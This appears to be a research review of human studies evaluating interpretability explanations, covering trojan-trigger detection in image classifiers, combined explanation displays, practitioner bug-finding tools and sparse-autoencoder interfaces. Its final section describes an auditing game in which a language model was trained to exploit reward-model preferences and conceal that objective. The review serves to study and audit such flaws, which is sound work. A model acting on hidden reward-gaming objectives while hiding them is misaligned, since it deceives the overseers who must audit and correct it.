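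The survey is weaker evidence about the displays described in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. All nine methods are meant to show what the trigger looks like, so the test did not mix kinds of view. A person who saw a fork-like shape had no attribution map to check whether the network responded to forks in real photographs. The images were also not linked to each other or to any other display.

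The task was also much easier than an audit. The researchers told each method which wrong answer to investigate, and supplied the affected category of photograph where a method could use it. An auditor who didn't know that "cicada" was the problem would have to look at 90 images for each of 1,000 categories, or 90,000 in all. The people surveyed only had to recognize the trigger in a list of eight. None of the wrong options for the fork trojan was an insect, so people who saw mostly cicadas in the images could not make the obvious mistake of choosing cicadas as the trigger.

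The multiple-choice format might affect which display performs best. People choosing from a list of eight can rely on faint resemblances, and 90 images offer more of those than ten do. If people had to name the trigger themselves, one clear picture might help more than many vague ones. Or the combined display might help more, because a vague shape is easier to name when a second method shows it differently.

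Finally, every question concerned a real trojan, and "none of these" was not an option. The survey therefore can't show whether 90 images would lead people to report more triggers in a clean network. It is feasible to include clean models, as *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) did. In that study, 15 people examined ten labelled examples and then marked 50 classifiers as poisoned or clean. One group worked from attribution maps, and the other two used an interactive tool to try out triggers on each classifier. With only five people per group, the study was far too small to settle much, but its design allows researchers to count false alarms.

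Larger surveys would be cheaper if a model could replace the human participants. Casper and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model that measures how well images match other images or text. CLIP did worse than people, and it gave the right answer the lowest confidence on the four methods that helped people most, with RFLA-Perturb lowest of all. CLIP's results would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing the best single method.

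### The 2024 competition

A public competition used the same benchmark from September 2023 to March 2024. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) offered $4,000 for a new method that helped people identify at least half of the trojans. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the twelve trojans, and the organizers again surveyed 100 people. The score to beat was 49%, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

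The nine methods together achieved that score. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the "best method" tested in 2023, which could easily mislead readers into thinking one method achieved it.

Yun and colleagues won and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. It penalizes patches that resemble the target category, and it compares the trojaned network's predictions with those of a clean one to find confusions that the trojan may have introduced. It then selects the most effective patches from several training runs. This one improved method, with ten images per trojan, outperformed nine older methods with 90, which shows that a better method can help more than eight additional ones. The result doesn't count against combining methods in general, since adding RFLA-Gen2 to the original nine might have raised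 their score as well.

The competition report nevertheless states that ensembles of methods "tend to perform better than any individual method alone", and cites the 2023 survey. The earlier draft of the 2023 paper called combinations the best overall without a caveat. The published version added that the margin was not statistically significant, but the competition's announcement and final report both omitted this. A reader who starts with the competition report would reasonably think the advantage is established, when the only evidence cited for it is a lead of 1.3 points.

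The organizers surveyed each entry separately, so the competition did not provide a new test of combined views. One entry, Nicolson's TextCAVs, displays words instead of images. It adapts TCAV to test a long list of concepts and shows the five with the most influence on a category in the trojaned network relative to a clean one. Showing those words beside RFLA-Gen2's images would have tested whether text helps people interpret an ambiguous picture.

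Moore and Shriver's FEUD, the entry that came second, combined several techniques in a single method. It synthesizes a rough trigger, generates a caption for it, and gives both to an image generator that redraws the trigger more clearly. The caption for the fork trojan correctly mentions a fork on a plate, but the one for elephant skin describes a plate of food with a banana, and the one for the apple describes someone holding a blue and green object. Because each step uses the output of the previous one, a wrong caption can push the final image towards something that was never in the trigger, and the viewer has no separate view that might expose the mistake.

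A bonus challenge was closer to a real audit. The network contained four more natural-feature trojans that the organizers had kept secret, and entrants had one guess to name each trigger, without a list of options.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
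| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The most common guess among the five entries was right for all four triggers, counting "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct, as the organizers did. No two entries made the same mistake. Someone who chose the most common guess for each trigger would therefore have matched the two best entries without knowing which they were. Four trojans are too few to show how often this would work, and the guesses came from specialists who had spent time with their own tools. But the result suggests that auditors could combine methods by interpreting each one separately and comparing the conclusions, instead of putting 90 images on one page.

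Both entries that found all four triggers also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. If auditors have a suitable clean model, this comparison may help them more than another view of the suspect network, but the competition did not test the two approaches against each other.

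## Experiments that combine several explanations

The nine methods in the trojan survey all produced pictures of a possible trigger. Other researchers have shown people different kinds of explanation together, such as a list of influential features beside a similar past case. Participants usually had to predict or understand a model, which had no planted flaw. The results still matter for auditing, because an auditor with several explanations also has to decide what to believe when they agree, conflict or answer different questions.

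### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. They used two classifiers. One judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the other judged from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested four kinds of explanation:

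- LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and lists the five features it selects, with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the classifier almost always gives the same answer.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known example and the features that make it similar.
- The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the answer changes.

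Hase and Bansal expected these explanations to complement each other, so they also tested a composite display with all four. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each student used one display with one classifier, and ten came back to try a different display and classifier.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the classifier's answer, and predicted its answer to an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

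| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The columns divide the same answers in two ways, by classifier and by test. Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, and neither was the composite's: LIME's on census records and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 changes would be significant by chance.

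On census records, students who saw the composite, which included LIME's list, improved by only 0.3 points, compared with 11.3 for students who saw LIME alone. In the trojan survey, people also identified the donut trigger less often when the best method's images came with 80 others. But the 95% margins of error for the census results are about 9 points for LIME and 10 for the composite, so the margin for the difference is roughly 14, and the 11-point gap could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the composite is better or worse than the best single explanation.

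Hase and Bansal describe a film review that shows why adding explanations may not help. The original sentence praised a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events", and the classifier labelled it positive. The label changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Even with explanations, students predicted this correctly only 7 times out of 13. All four explanations were of the original sentence, and none showed how the new words would affect the label. Anchor's rule required the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed. LIME gave the replaced words tiny weights, the decision boundary method made different edits, and the prototype was a review of another film with no words marked as important.

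### Finding wrong predictions

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, set a task much closer to an audit, and their results are more favourable to combined explanations. They gave 30 data scientists, from students to researchers, a model that predicts whether a hospital patient with COVID-19 will develop acute kidney injury. The participants saw its predictions for 12 patients, half of which were wrong, and judged whether each was right.

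Participants judged each prediction three times. They first saw an attribution chart, the equivalent of an attribution map for tabular data. They then also saw a what-if curve, which shows how the prediction would change if one variable changed. Finally, they saw a second attribution chart, made by a different method, and a second curve.

| | One explanation | Four explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 52.2% | 65.8% |
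| "Definitely" right or wrong | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |

Part of the accuracy gain comes from people giving an opinion where they had previously answered "I don't know", which counted as incorrect. Excluding those answers, accuracy rises from about 60% to 69%.

This is still a sizeable gain, but it may not come from the combination. Everyone saw the explanations in the same order, and nobody spent the extra time with only the first one. The first explanation may also have been a weak one. Participants said it had influenced them most in only 17% of cases, compared with 35% for the explanations they saw last, so one of the later ones might have helped as much alone as the full set did. The choice of patients also favoured the full set. Baniecki and colleagues started with 24 patients and kept the 12 on whom three experts, using all the explanations, agreed most. Even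 so, accuracy fell at one of the steps for two of the 12.

More detail had the opposite effect in Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues' *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some could see how much the model added or subtracted for each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

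People who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at predicting its outputs, but this didn't help them notice its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure on the screen corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with lower prices, had the same result.

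Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In their fourth experiment, they gave some people a note saying that certain apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight features of the larger model also did worst on ordinary apartments, although the researchers only looked for this after seeing the results.

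Baniecki and colleagues' data scientists knew they were looking for wrong predictions, while the people estimating prices in the other study had no particular reason to expect a strange apartment. Extra detail may help someone check a case they already suspect but make it harder to notice which cases are suspicious. An auditor has to both find suspicious cases and check them, and in a training set as large as the fork classifier's, finding the odd photographs takes most of the effort.

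Of the 21 data scientists who answered a question about the drawbacks of the extra explanations, 15 mentioned the risk of cognitive load. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, measured load with a standard questionnaire while 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker. When participants had an explanation of the software's recommendations, their ratings of mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100 and of effort from 64.3 to 57.7, although the overall load score did not change significantly. The round without an explanation always came first, so practice may account for some of the drop. One explanation can apparently save at least as much work as it takes to read, but no participant had to read several.

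### Taking agreement as confirmation

People can also misread an explanation, and a second one doesn't necessarily correct the misreading. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score: an attribution chart, a set of what-if curves, and a counterfactual, which describes small changes that would produce a different score.

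For each explanation, they answered four questions: which features mattered most, whether a given feature helped or hurt the applicant, what would happen if that feature increased, and what the applicant could change to get a better score. None of the explanations had enough information to answer all four.

The interviewees generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed and worked out an answer anyway. For example, all nine ranked the features by looking at the what-if curves, often assuming that the steepest curve belonged to the most important feature. This seems reasonable, but a curve shows what would happen if a value changed, while an attribution score gives credit for the value the applicant already has. The difference is easiest to see in a linear model with independent features. SHAP, the attribution method in this study,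 would then give feature $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the slope of the curve, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value. An applicant with an exactly average record of paying on time would get a score of zero for that feature, however steep its curve.

The researchers then showed all three explanations together in a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. The interviewees tended to choose the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for every question. One had ranked the features from the curves and, because the attribution chart seemed to agree, concluded that this was a valid way to read the curves. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution chart and ignored it. A chatbot that responded to questions with the appropriate explanation also often failed to correct these beliefs. Nine interviews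 are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that people can become more confident in a wrong method even when the right answer is in front of them.

Experts may also read too much into agreement between explanations. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) showed seven machine-learning developers a ranking of a model's most important features, then three alternative rankings. Three of the developers became more confident about features that ranked highly in several lists. But all four rankings summarized the same SHAP scores in different ways, such as by average size or range, so they could agree even if the scores were wrong.

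A calculation with invented numbers shows how much independent errors matter. Suppose half of an auditor's suspicions are right, and each view supports 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If one view supports a suspicion, the chance that it is right rises from 50% to 73%. Support from a second view whose errors are independent of the first's raises it to 88%. If the second view always gives the same result as the first because both use the same scores, the chance stays at 73%, but the auditor may feel as sure as if it were 88%.

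Disagreement was often more useful to the developers. Five of the seven investigated, or planned to investigate, features whose rank changed from list to list. One traced a disagreement about capital gains to a few extreme values in the data. Another followed up one of the new rankings and found a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a data error. The extra rankings also made the developers less certain that they understood the model. One said they had "broadened my confidence intervals". Okeson and colleagues hadn't planted a flaw, so they couldn't measure whether the developers' conclusions became more accurate. The developers' main complaint was the time it would take to compare the lists.

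Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, directly compared explanations that agreed with explanations that disagreed. In their first experiment, 213 people judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. The language model GPT-4o wrote two explanations for each claim. The content explanation discussed the wording, and the social explanation discussed the speaker and the setting. Each explanation suggested either that the claim was true or that it was false.

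| Explanations shown | Correct judgements | Rated usefulness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | |
| Content only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, agreeing | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, conflicting | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Pairs of explanations that agreed helped participants most, but that benefit depends on the explanations being right. When Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a larger pool of claims, its final verdicts were correct only 44% of the time when its two explanations agreed, compared with 87% when they conflicted. The participants reached 85%, so most of the agreeing pairs they saw were probably right. The experiment therefore shows that agreement is persuasive, but not that it is reliable.

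When two explanations conflict, one must be wrong. In a second experiment, 231 people judged claims about COVID-19 or politics after seeing one explanation and again after seeing a second. Their final accuracy was 69% to 78% when the explanations agreed and 22% to 35% when they conflicted. The latter is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so people must often have sided with the wrong explanation.

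In the first experiment, Gong and colleagues found no strong evidence that conflicting pairs made people stick to their initial judgement more than other explanations did, so confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may not explain the result. In written answers from the second experiment, some participants said the explanations had reinforced their first impression, while others described weighing the two against each other and changing their mind or becoming less sure. These explanations were about claims, not a suspect model, but an auditor faces a similar choice when a heatmap and a feature visualization conflict.

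### Liking a display and learning from it

People who saw conflicting pairs of explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw no explanation, and their accuracy was the lowest among the four displays. But they rated the pairs as more useful than others rated either explanation alone. If Gong and colleagues had collected only ratings, the conflicting pair would have looked like the second-best display.

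Hase and Bansal found a similar mismatch when they asked students to rate how well an explanation showed why the classifier had given its answer. Students rated the composite second to LIME for both classifiers, at 4.5 out of 7 on film reviews and 5.1 on census records. Yet on census records it improved their predictions less than any other display. Ratings of individual explanations were also a poor guide to prediction accuracy. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census records was similar. These results are compatible with a weak relationship, but not one strong enough to use for choosing between displays.

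Readers may like a fuller display partly because it is more likely to contain something that fits what they already think. Gong and colleagues considered this explanation for their ratings, but their data did not clearly support it. Readers may also rate a display more highly just because it contains more information, whether or not they can use it.

Some studies of combined displays mainly measure how people feel about them. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people examine three explanations either one after another or all together. They found no significant difference in satisfaction, but with ten people in each group they could easily have missed one. Even a large difference in satisfaction would not have shown which arrangement made people better at finding mistakes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users'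 Decisions* (2025) cites research in which health experts benefited from combined explanations, and notes that such combinations have been little studied with lay users.

### Saying what an explanation leaves out

The interviews suggested that a second explanation might not be enough by itself, so Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment that combined the second explanation with a statement of what the first couldn't show.

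The 316 participants each saw either attribution charts or what-if curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanations and a short note about what they communicate. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the explanation couldn't answer a question and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied another explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

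| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated, then a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution charts, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Attribution charts, "cannot tell" questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| What-if curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| What-if curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The paper reports overall scores of 49.3% and 76.0% for attribution charts, but its separate scores for the two kinds of question imply about 44% and 72%. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

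Accuracy also rose on the questions that did have an answer, from 68% to 80% for attribution charts. It should have fallen if people were simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. The two groups with a chatbot took about 16 minutes to complete the study, compared with 10 for the group without one, so extra time could explain part of their lead over that group. It can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, where adding the second explanation raised accuracy by 14.5 points for attribution charts and 22.7 for what-if curves.

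This is the strongest evidence in any of these experiments that a second explanation can correct a misreading. But no group had a dashboard, and every group that received a second explanation also received a statement of the first one's limits. So the evidence that a second explanation is not enough by itself still comes from nine interviews. Xuan and colleagues had also given the chatbot a list of common misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of information. An auditing tool would lack this advantage, because it would have to deal with mistakes that its designers had not anticipated.

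Ratings were again a poor guide to how well people understood the explanations. People who learned only about the limits of attribution charts understood the charts better than people without a chatbot, but rated them as less detailed. A designer trying to satisfy users might remove the warnings, which would lower accuracy by 12 points. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly among the three groups.

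### When a second explanation corrects an error

Suppose an auditor notices that the fork classifier has labelled several dinner tables "cicada" and suspects that plates are responsible. A heatmap highlights the fork and the rim of the plate beside it. A cluster map groups the dinner tables together, and nearly all of them have plates. Both views fit the suspicion, so the auditor becomes more confident. But both would look the same if forks were responsible, so the second view has strengthened a mistaken belief without adding any evidence for it.

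A feature visualization of the cicada output is more likely to correct the mistake, because prongs and plates have different shapes. It would still fail if the image were unreadable, or if the auditor had already settled on plates and read every curved line as a rim. Telling the auditor what the earlier views can't show would help. For example, an auditor who knows that a cluster map can't separate objects that usually appear together has a reason to keep looking.

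A second explanation is therefore most likely to correct an auditor's mistaken belief if it would look different when the belief is wrong and the auditor knows what difference to look for. Two views that depend on the same scores often look the same whether or not the belief is right. The interviewees with the dashboard had the right information but didn't know that it contradicted their method.

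The order of work may also matter. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every apartment's price before learning that there was a model. Those who could then see inside the model corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already noticed the odd apartments. Auditors could similarly write down what they expect before opening another view. For example, if plates cause the answer "cicada", the classifier should often give that answer for photographs of plates without forks, which the auditor can test.

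## What practitioners do with several views

In the experiments above, researchers mostly decided which explanations people saw and which question they answered. Practitioners must decide for themselves which view to open, what counts as a flaw and when to stop looking. Watching them work can reveal why people miss a flaw even when one of their views shows it.

### Looking for bugs in a bird classifier

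Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a classifier for ten bird species. In the scenario, an intern had built the classifier and left, and the practitioner had to decide whether the company could deploy it and what to fix. Six of the 18 had built at most one image model.

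The researchers planted flaws in the classifier by choosing its training pictures. Every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did, so the classifier relied on the cactus and failed on woodpeckers without one. The training pictures of pine grosbeaks showed only red males, so the classifier made mistakes on the yellow females. It recognized hooded mergansers by the water around them, but an ordinary accuracy test would miss this flaw because the test pictures also had water and its answers were still right.

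The interface centred on a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier mistook each species for each of the others. Clicking on a cell opened its photographs, with a heatmap for each and a ranked list of features in words, such as "cactus" or "red crown". To make the lists, crowd workers named what the heatmaps highlighted, and software identified which names were associated with which of the classifier's answers. Users could also search for a feature or read what a bird expert would look for in each species.

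Practitioners got one point for identifying a flaw and a suitable fix, and half a point for the flaw alone. They averaged 3.5 points, and the best scored 7. Balayn and colleagues count two-thirds of them as successful. However, the researchers helped by bringing up four specific failures for discussion after letting people explore freely. Few practitioners thought to look for flaws behind correct answers until someone prompted them.

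Those who found few bugs did so for different reasons. Some people with little experience of image models found one bug or none because they didn't know where to start, what to do next or what fixes were possible. Hearing how others had used the views was enough to help people who were stuck get going. Three of the most experienced practitioners also found fewer than two bugs. They didn't want to look for bugs by examining the classifier's features, and one cared only about a kind of unforeseen error that the interface didn't cover. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their plots and don't say whether the average of 3.5 includes them. If it doesn't, the average for all 18 is about 3.

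Successful practitioners followed no standard order. Some formed a suspicion from a few heatmaps and checked it against the lists, while others started with the lists and looked for examples. The lists were better for finding common problems, and the photographs for rare ones. In one case, people needed both to explain why the classifier had mistaken a single American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak. The lists showed that the classifier associated red with pine grosbeaks, and the photograph showed that the goldfinch looked red because of the picture's brightness, which the lists didn't record.

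All but one of the practitioners preferred pictures to text, but they often needed the text to tell which part of the bird a heatmap highlighted. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar need when 24 people tried mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Participants preferred explanations that named or located a bird part when they hovered over them to static ones. Another version let them edit the bird and watch the explanation change. Half found it overwhelming, although six used it to correct their reading of a confusing chart. The study compared the versions by ratings and preferences, so it can't show which would help people find flaws.

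Balayn and colleagues also saw people misread the views. Some assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted on a correctly classified bird must be a sensible feature, an assumption that would hide the merganser flaw. Others settled on a suspicion after a few pictures and never checked it. One decided that the classifier was biased towards colour in general, treated pictures of other species as confirmation, and didn't work out which colours or species were affected. Only two of the 18 asked how the heatmaps were made. The paper describes these mistaken reports but doesn't count them, so the number of false leads is unknown.

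The main limitation for judging combined views is that every practitioner had all of them. A practitioner with only the confusion matrix and the photographs might also have noticed the cacti. Balayn and colleagues argue that varied explanations encouraged people to check their suspicions, since most of their earlier interviewees skipped that step. But those interviewees discussed a hypothetical model and had no working tool, which could explain the difference just as well.

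### Approving a model because it has charts

Practitioners can also use an interface fluently and still learn little about the model's flaws. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each used one of two popular tools, either SHAP or a generalized additive model. The additive model adds up a separate effect for each input, so each effect can have its own graph. Both tools provided three views: a ranking of features across the whole dataset, a graph for each feature, and a breakdown of individual predictions.

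The researchers asked about six common problems, four of which were faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the graph.

| Problem | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| The same job category under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | 3 |
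| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may be out of date | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to guide improvements | 8 |

On average, people noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, but only one of the four faults in the data. The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted, and the questions pointed people to the right feature. Yet people rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two, by contrast, made little use of a tool that wasn't explained the way they had expected.

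Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. For about half, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the overall ranking and the individual breakdowns so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready to deploy as people who saw the real charts. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably. One person with scrambled charts wrote that "the charts in combination help you infer reasonable things about the model". Seeing several views can apparently make a wrong explanation more convincing, as the dashboard interviews also suggested.

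Part of the problem was that people didn't know what the charts measured. At most 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on any of the three kinds of chart, and about half had no correct idea of it. More experienced people read values from the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (r = .49), though reading a value correctly is easier than realizing that it shouldn't be there.

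The survey also found that people who used the additive model answered more questions correctly and reported less mental effort than those who used SHAP, although the two tools were explaining different models. Everyone had all three views from their tool, so neither part of the research can show whether one good graph would have worked better.

### How developers test multi-view systems for language models

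Several recent systems link views of a language model's internals. Most are for exploring the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) links six views. The user types a concept, and two views help refine the query and choose a layer of the model. A third view maps the features, grouping those with similar descriptions, and a fourth shows the words and texts that activate a chosen feature. The last two let the user test the feature on new text, or strengthen and weaken it to see how the model's output changes.

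A worked example shows why the links might help. One feature's description mentioned plants, but a chart comparing descriptions with activations showed a text that didn't fit. It used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responded partly to the word itself. A user who saw only the description would have missed this.

In the user study, 12 computer science students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice, then rated the system. Li and colleagues could have scored the first task, but they report no success rates or completion times. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. Of the 120 ratings, four were neutral and none was negative, so the ratings barely distinguish one view from another.

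SAEfarer is closer to an auditing tool because it directs users to a model's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies it to a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One tab summarizes the model's performance. A second ranks features by how often they occur with a chosen error, such as labelling a technology story as business. A third shows a single feature's example texts, confusion matrix and relationship to the model's predictions, and lets users test new text.

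Five PhD students explored the news model for 30 minutes, with suggested questions such as which features went with mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues then interviewed them and gave them a standard usability questionnaire, on which the system scored 79 out of 100, or "good". The interviews showed that students who found a feature with many errors couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled, because the display included only a few words around each activation. Most students also wanted to see all the features active in one text. These findings are useful to a designer, but nobody counted how many real weaknesses the students identified.

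*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring accuracy. Users of its system look for faults in features or in their descriptions, which language models usually write. For each feature, the system links example texts, descriptions from three language models, and automatic scores for those descriptions. Three experts each worked through 16,384 features in about two hours. They sorted between 138 and 168 items by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

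Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference labels for 233 features. They scored the match using macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| Each expert, with the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Each expert's own labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
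| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts recognized 67 to 87% of the features that responded to texts with nothing in common, while the automatic scores recognized 10%. Most of the experts' overall advantage disappeared when the classifier extended their judgements. The combined figure of 0.62 is also inflated, because the reference set contains only features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so it doesn't measure performance on the other 16,151. One of the system's developers set the reference labels with help from a language model, using the same displays as the experts, so the labels aren't an independent standard of truth.

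The comparison with automatic scores tests whether having a person helps, not whether having several views does. An expert with only the example texts might have done equally well. All three experts made little use of the automatic scores they were shown, and the one who consulted them never changed a judgement as a result. That expert also read the descriptions before the texts and later had to reverse three labels, mistakes that Kim and colleagues attribute to this habit. The two who read the texts first didn't have this problem.

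| Evaluation | Participants | Known faults | Compared with one of its own views | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balayn and colleagues | 18 | Planted in the model | No | Flaws and fixes found |
| Kaur and colleagues, observation | 11 | Mostly planted in the data | No | Problems noticed |
| Li and colleagues (ConceptViz) | 12 | None | No | Ratings |
| Kerrigan and colleagues (SAEfarer) | 5 | None | No | Interviews, usability score |
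| Kim and colleagues (DECODE) | 3 | None | No | Agreement with reference labels |

The five evaluations can show how people work, where they get confused and which views they ignore. A success rate alone would not have revealed that SAEfarer's text snippets were too short or that reading order mattered in DECODE. But none of the evaluations compared a full interface with one of its views, so they can't show that the extra views led to any of the discoveries people made. None of the three language-model systems was tested with a planted flaw either.

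### Why experiments are rare

This pattern is common in visual analytics, the field that designs such systems. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, examined 230 systems papers from three major conferences between 2007 and 2021. About 48% used case studies and 32% used interviews, while fewer than 7% used experiments. Preliminary results for later years look similar.

Developers have practical reasons for using case studies. Kim and colleagues chose them because the field is young and the task requires a lot of specialist knowledge. Few people have that knowledge, and a small group can't provide a precise comparison. If each expert audits four models with a full interface and four with a single view, and the results are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference in success rates would be up to 20 percentage points with 12 experts and up to 40 with three. A case study needs only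 a few experts and a realistic problem. *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* (2019) describes this as the method's advantage but warns that the evaluators' own views can strongly affect the results.

The tasks are also hard to standardize. Zhang points out that analysts may have vague goals and use different methods, and that requiring them all to use the same method may leave some with one they don't know. Planting a flaw solves part of this problem, because people can search however they like and still be scored by the same criteria. Balayn and colleagues did this in one-hour sessions.

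Another obstacle is finding a fair comparison for a system. For *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022) interviewed researchers who cited a lack of suitable rival systems, shared benchmarks and software that others could run. One suggestion was to remove parts of a system and see what changes, which requires no rival system. Zhang proposes testing a system's core tools separately, which is easier but can't show whether they work better together. Li and colleagues could have used the first approach by hiding some of ConceptViz's views from half of their participants during the "negative emotions" task and comparing the features each half chose.

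## Audits of language models by human teams and AI agents

Human teams tried auditing language models before AI agents did, but expert auditors are scarce. Researchers can run the same AI agent hundreds of times with each set of tools, which makes controlled comparisons practical.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and other groups look for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model got its flaw. It first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the automated systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52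 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

The teams had to find the objective behind these habits, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in early work on this model depended on access to its training data. Interpretability tools could help, but they did so by leading auditors back to the incriminating documents in that data.

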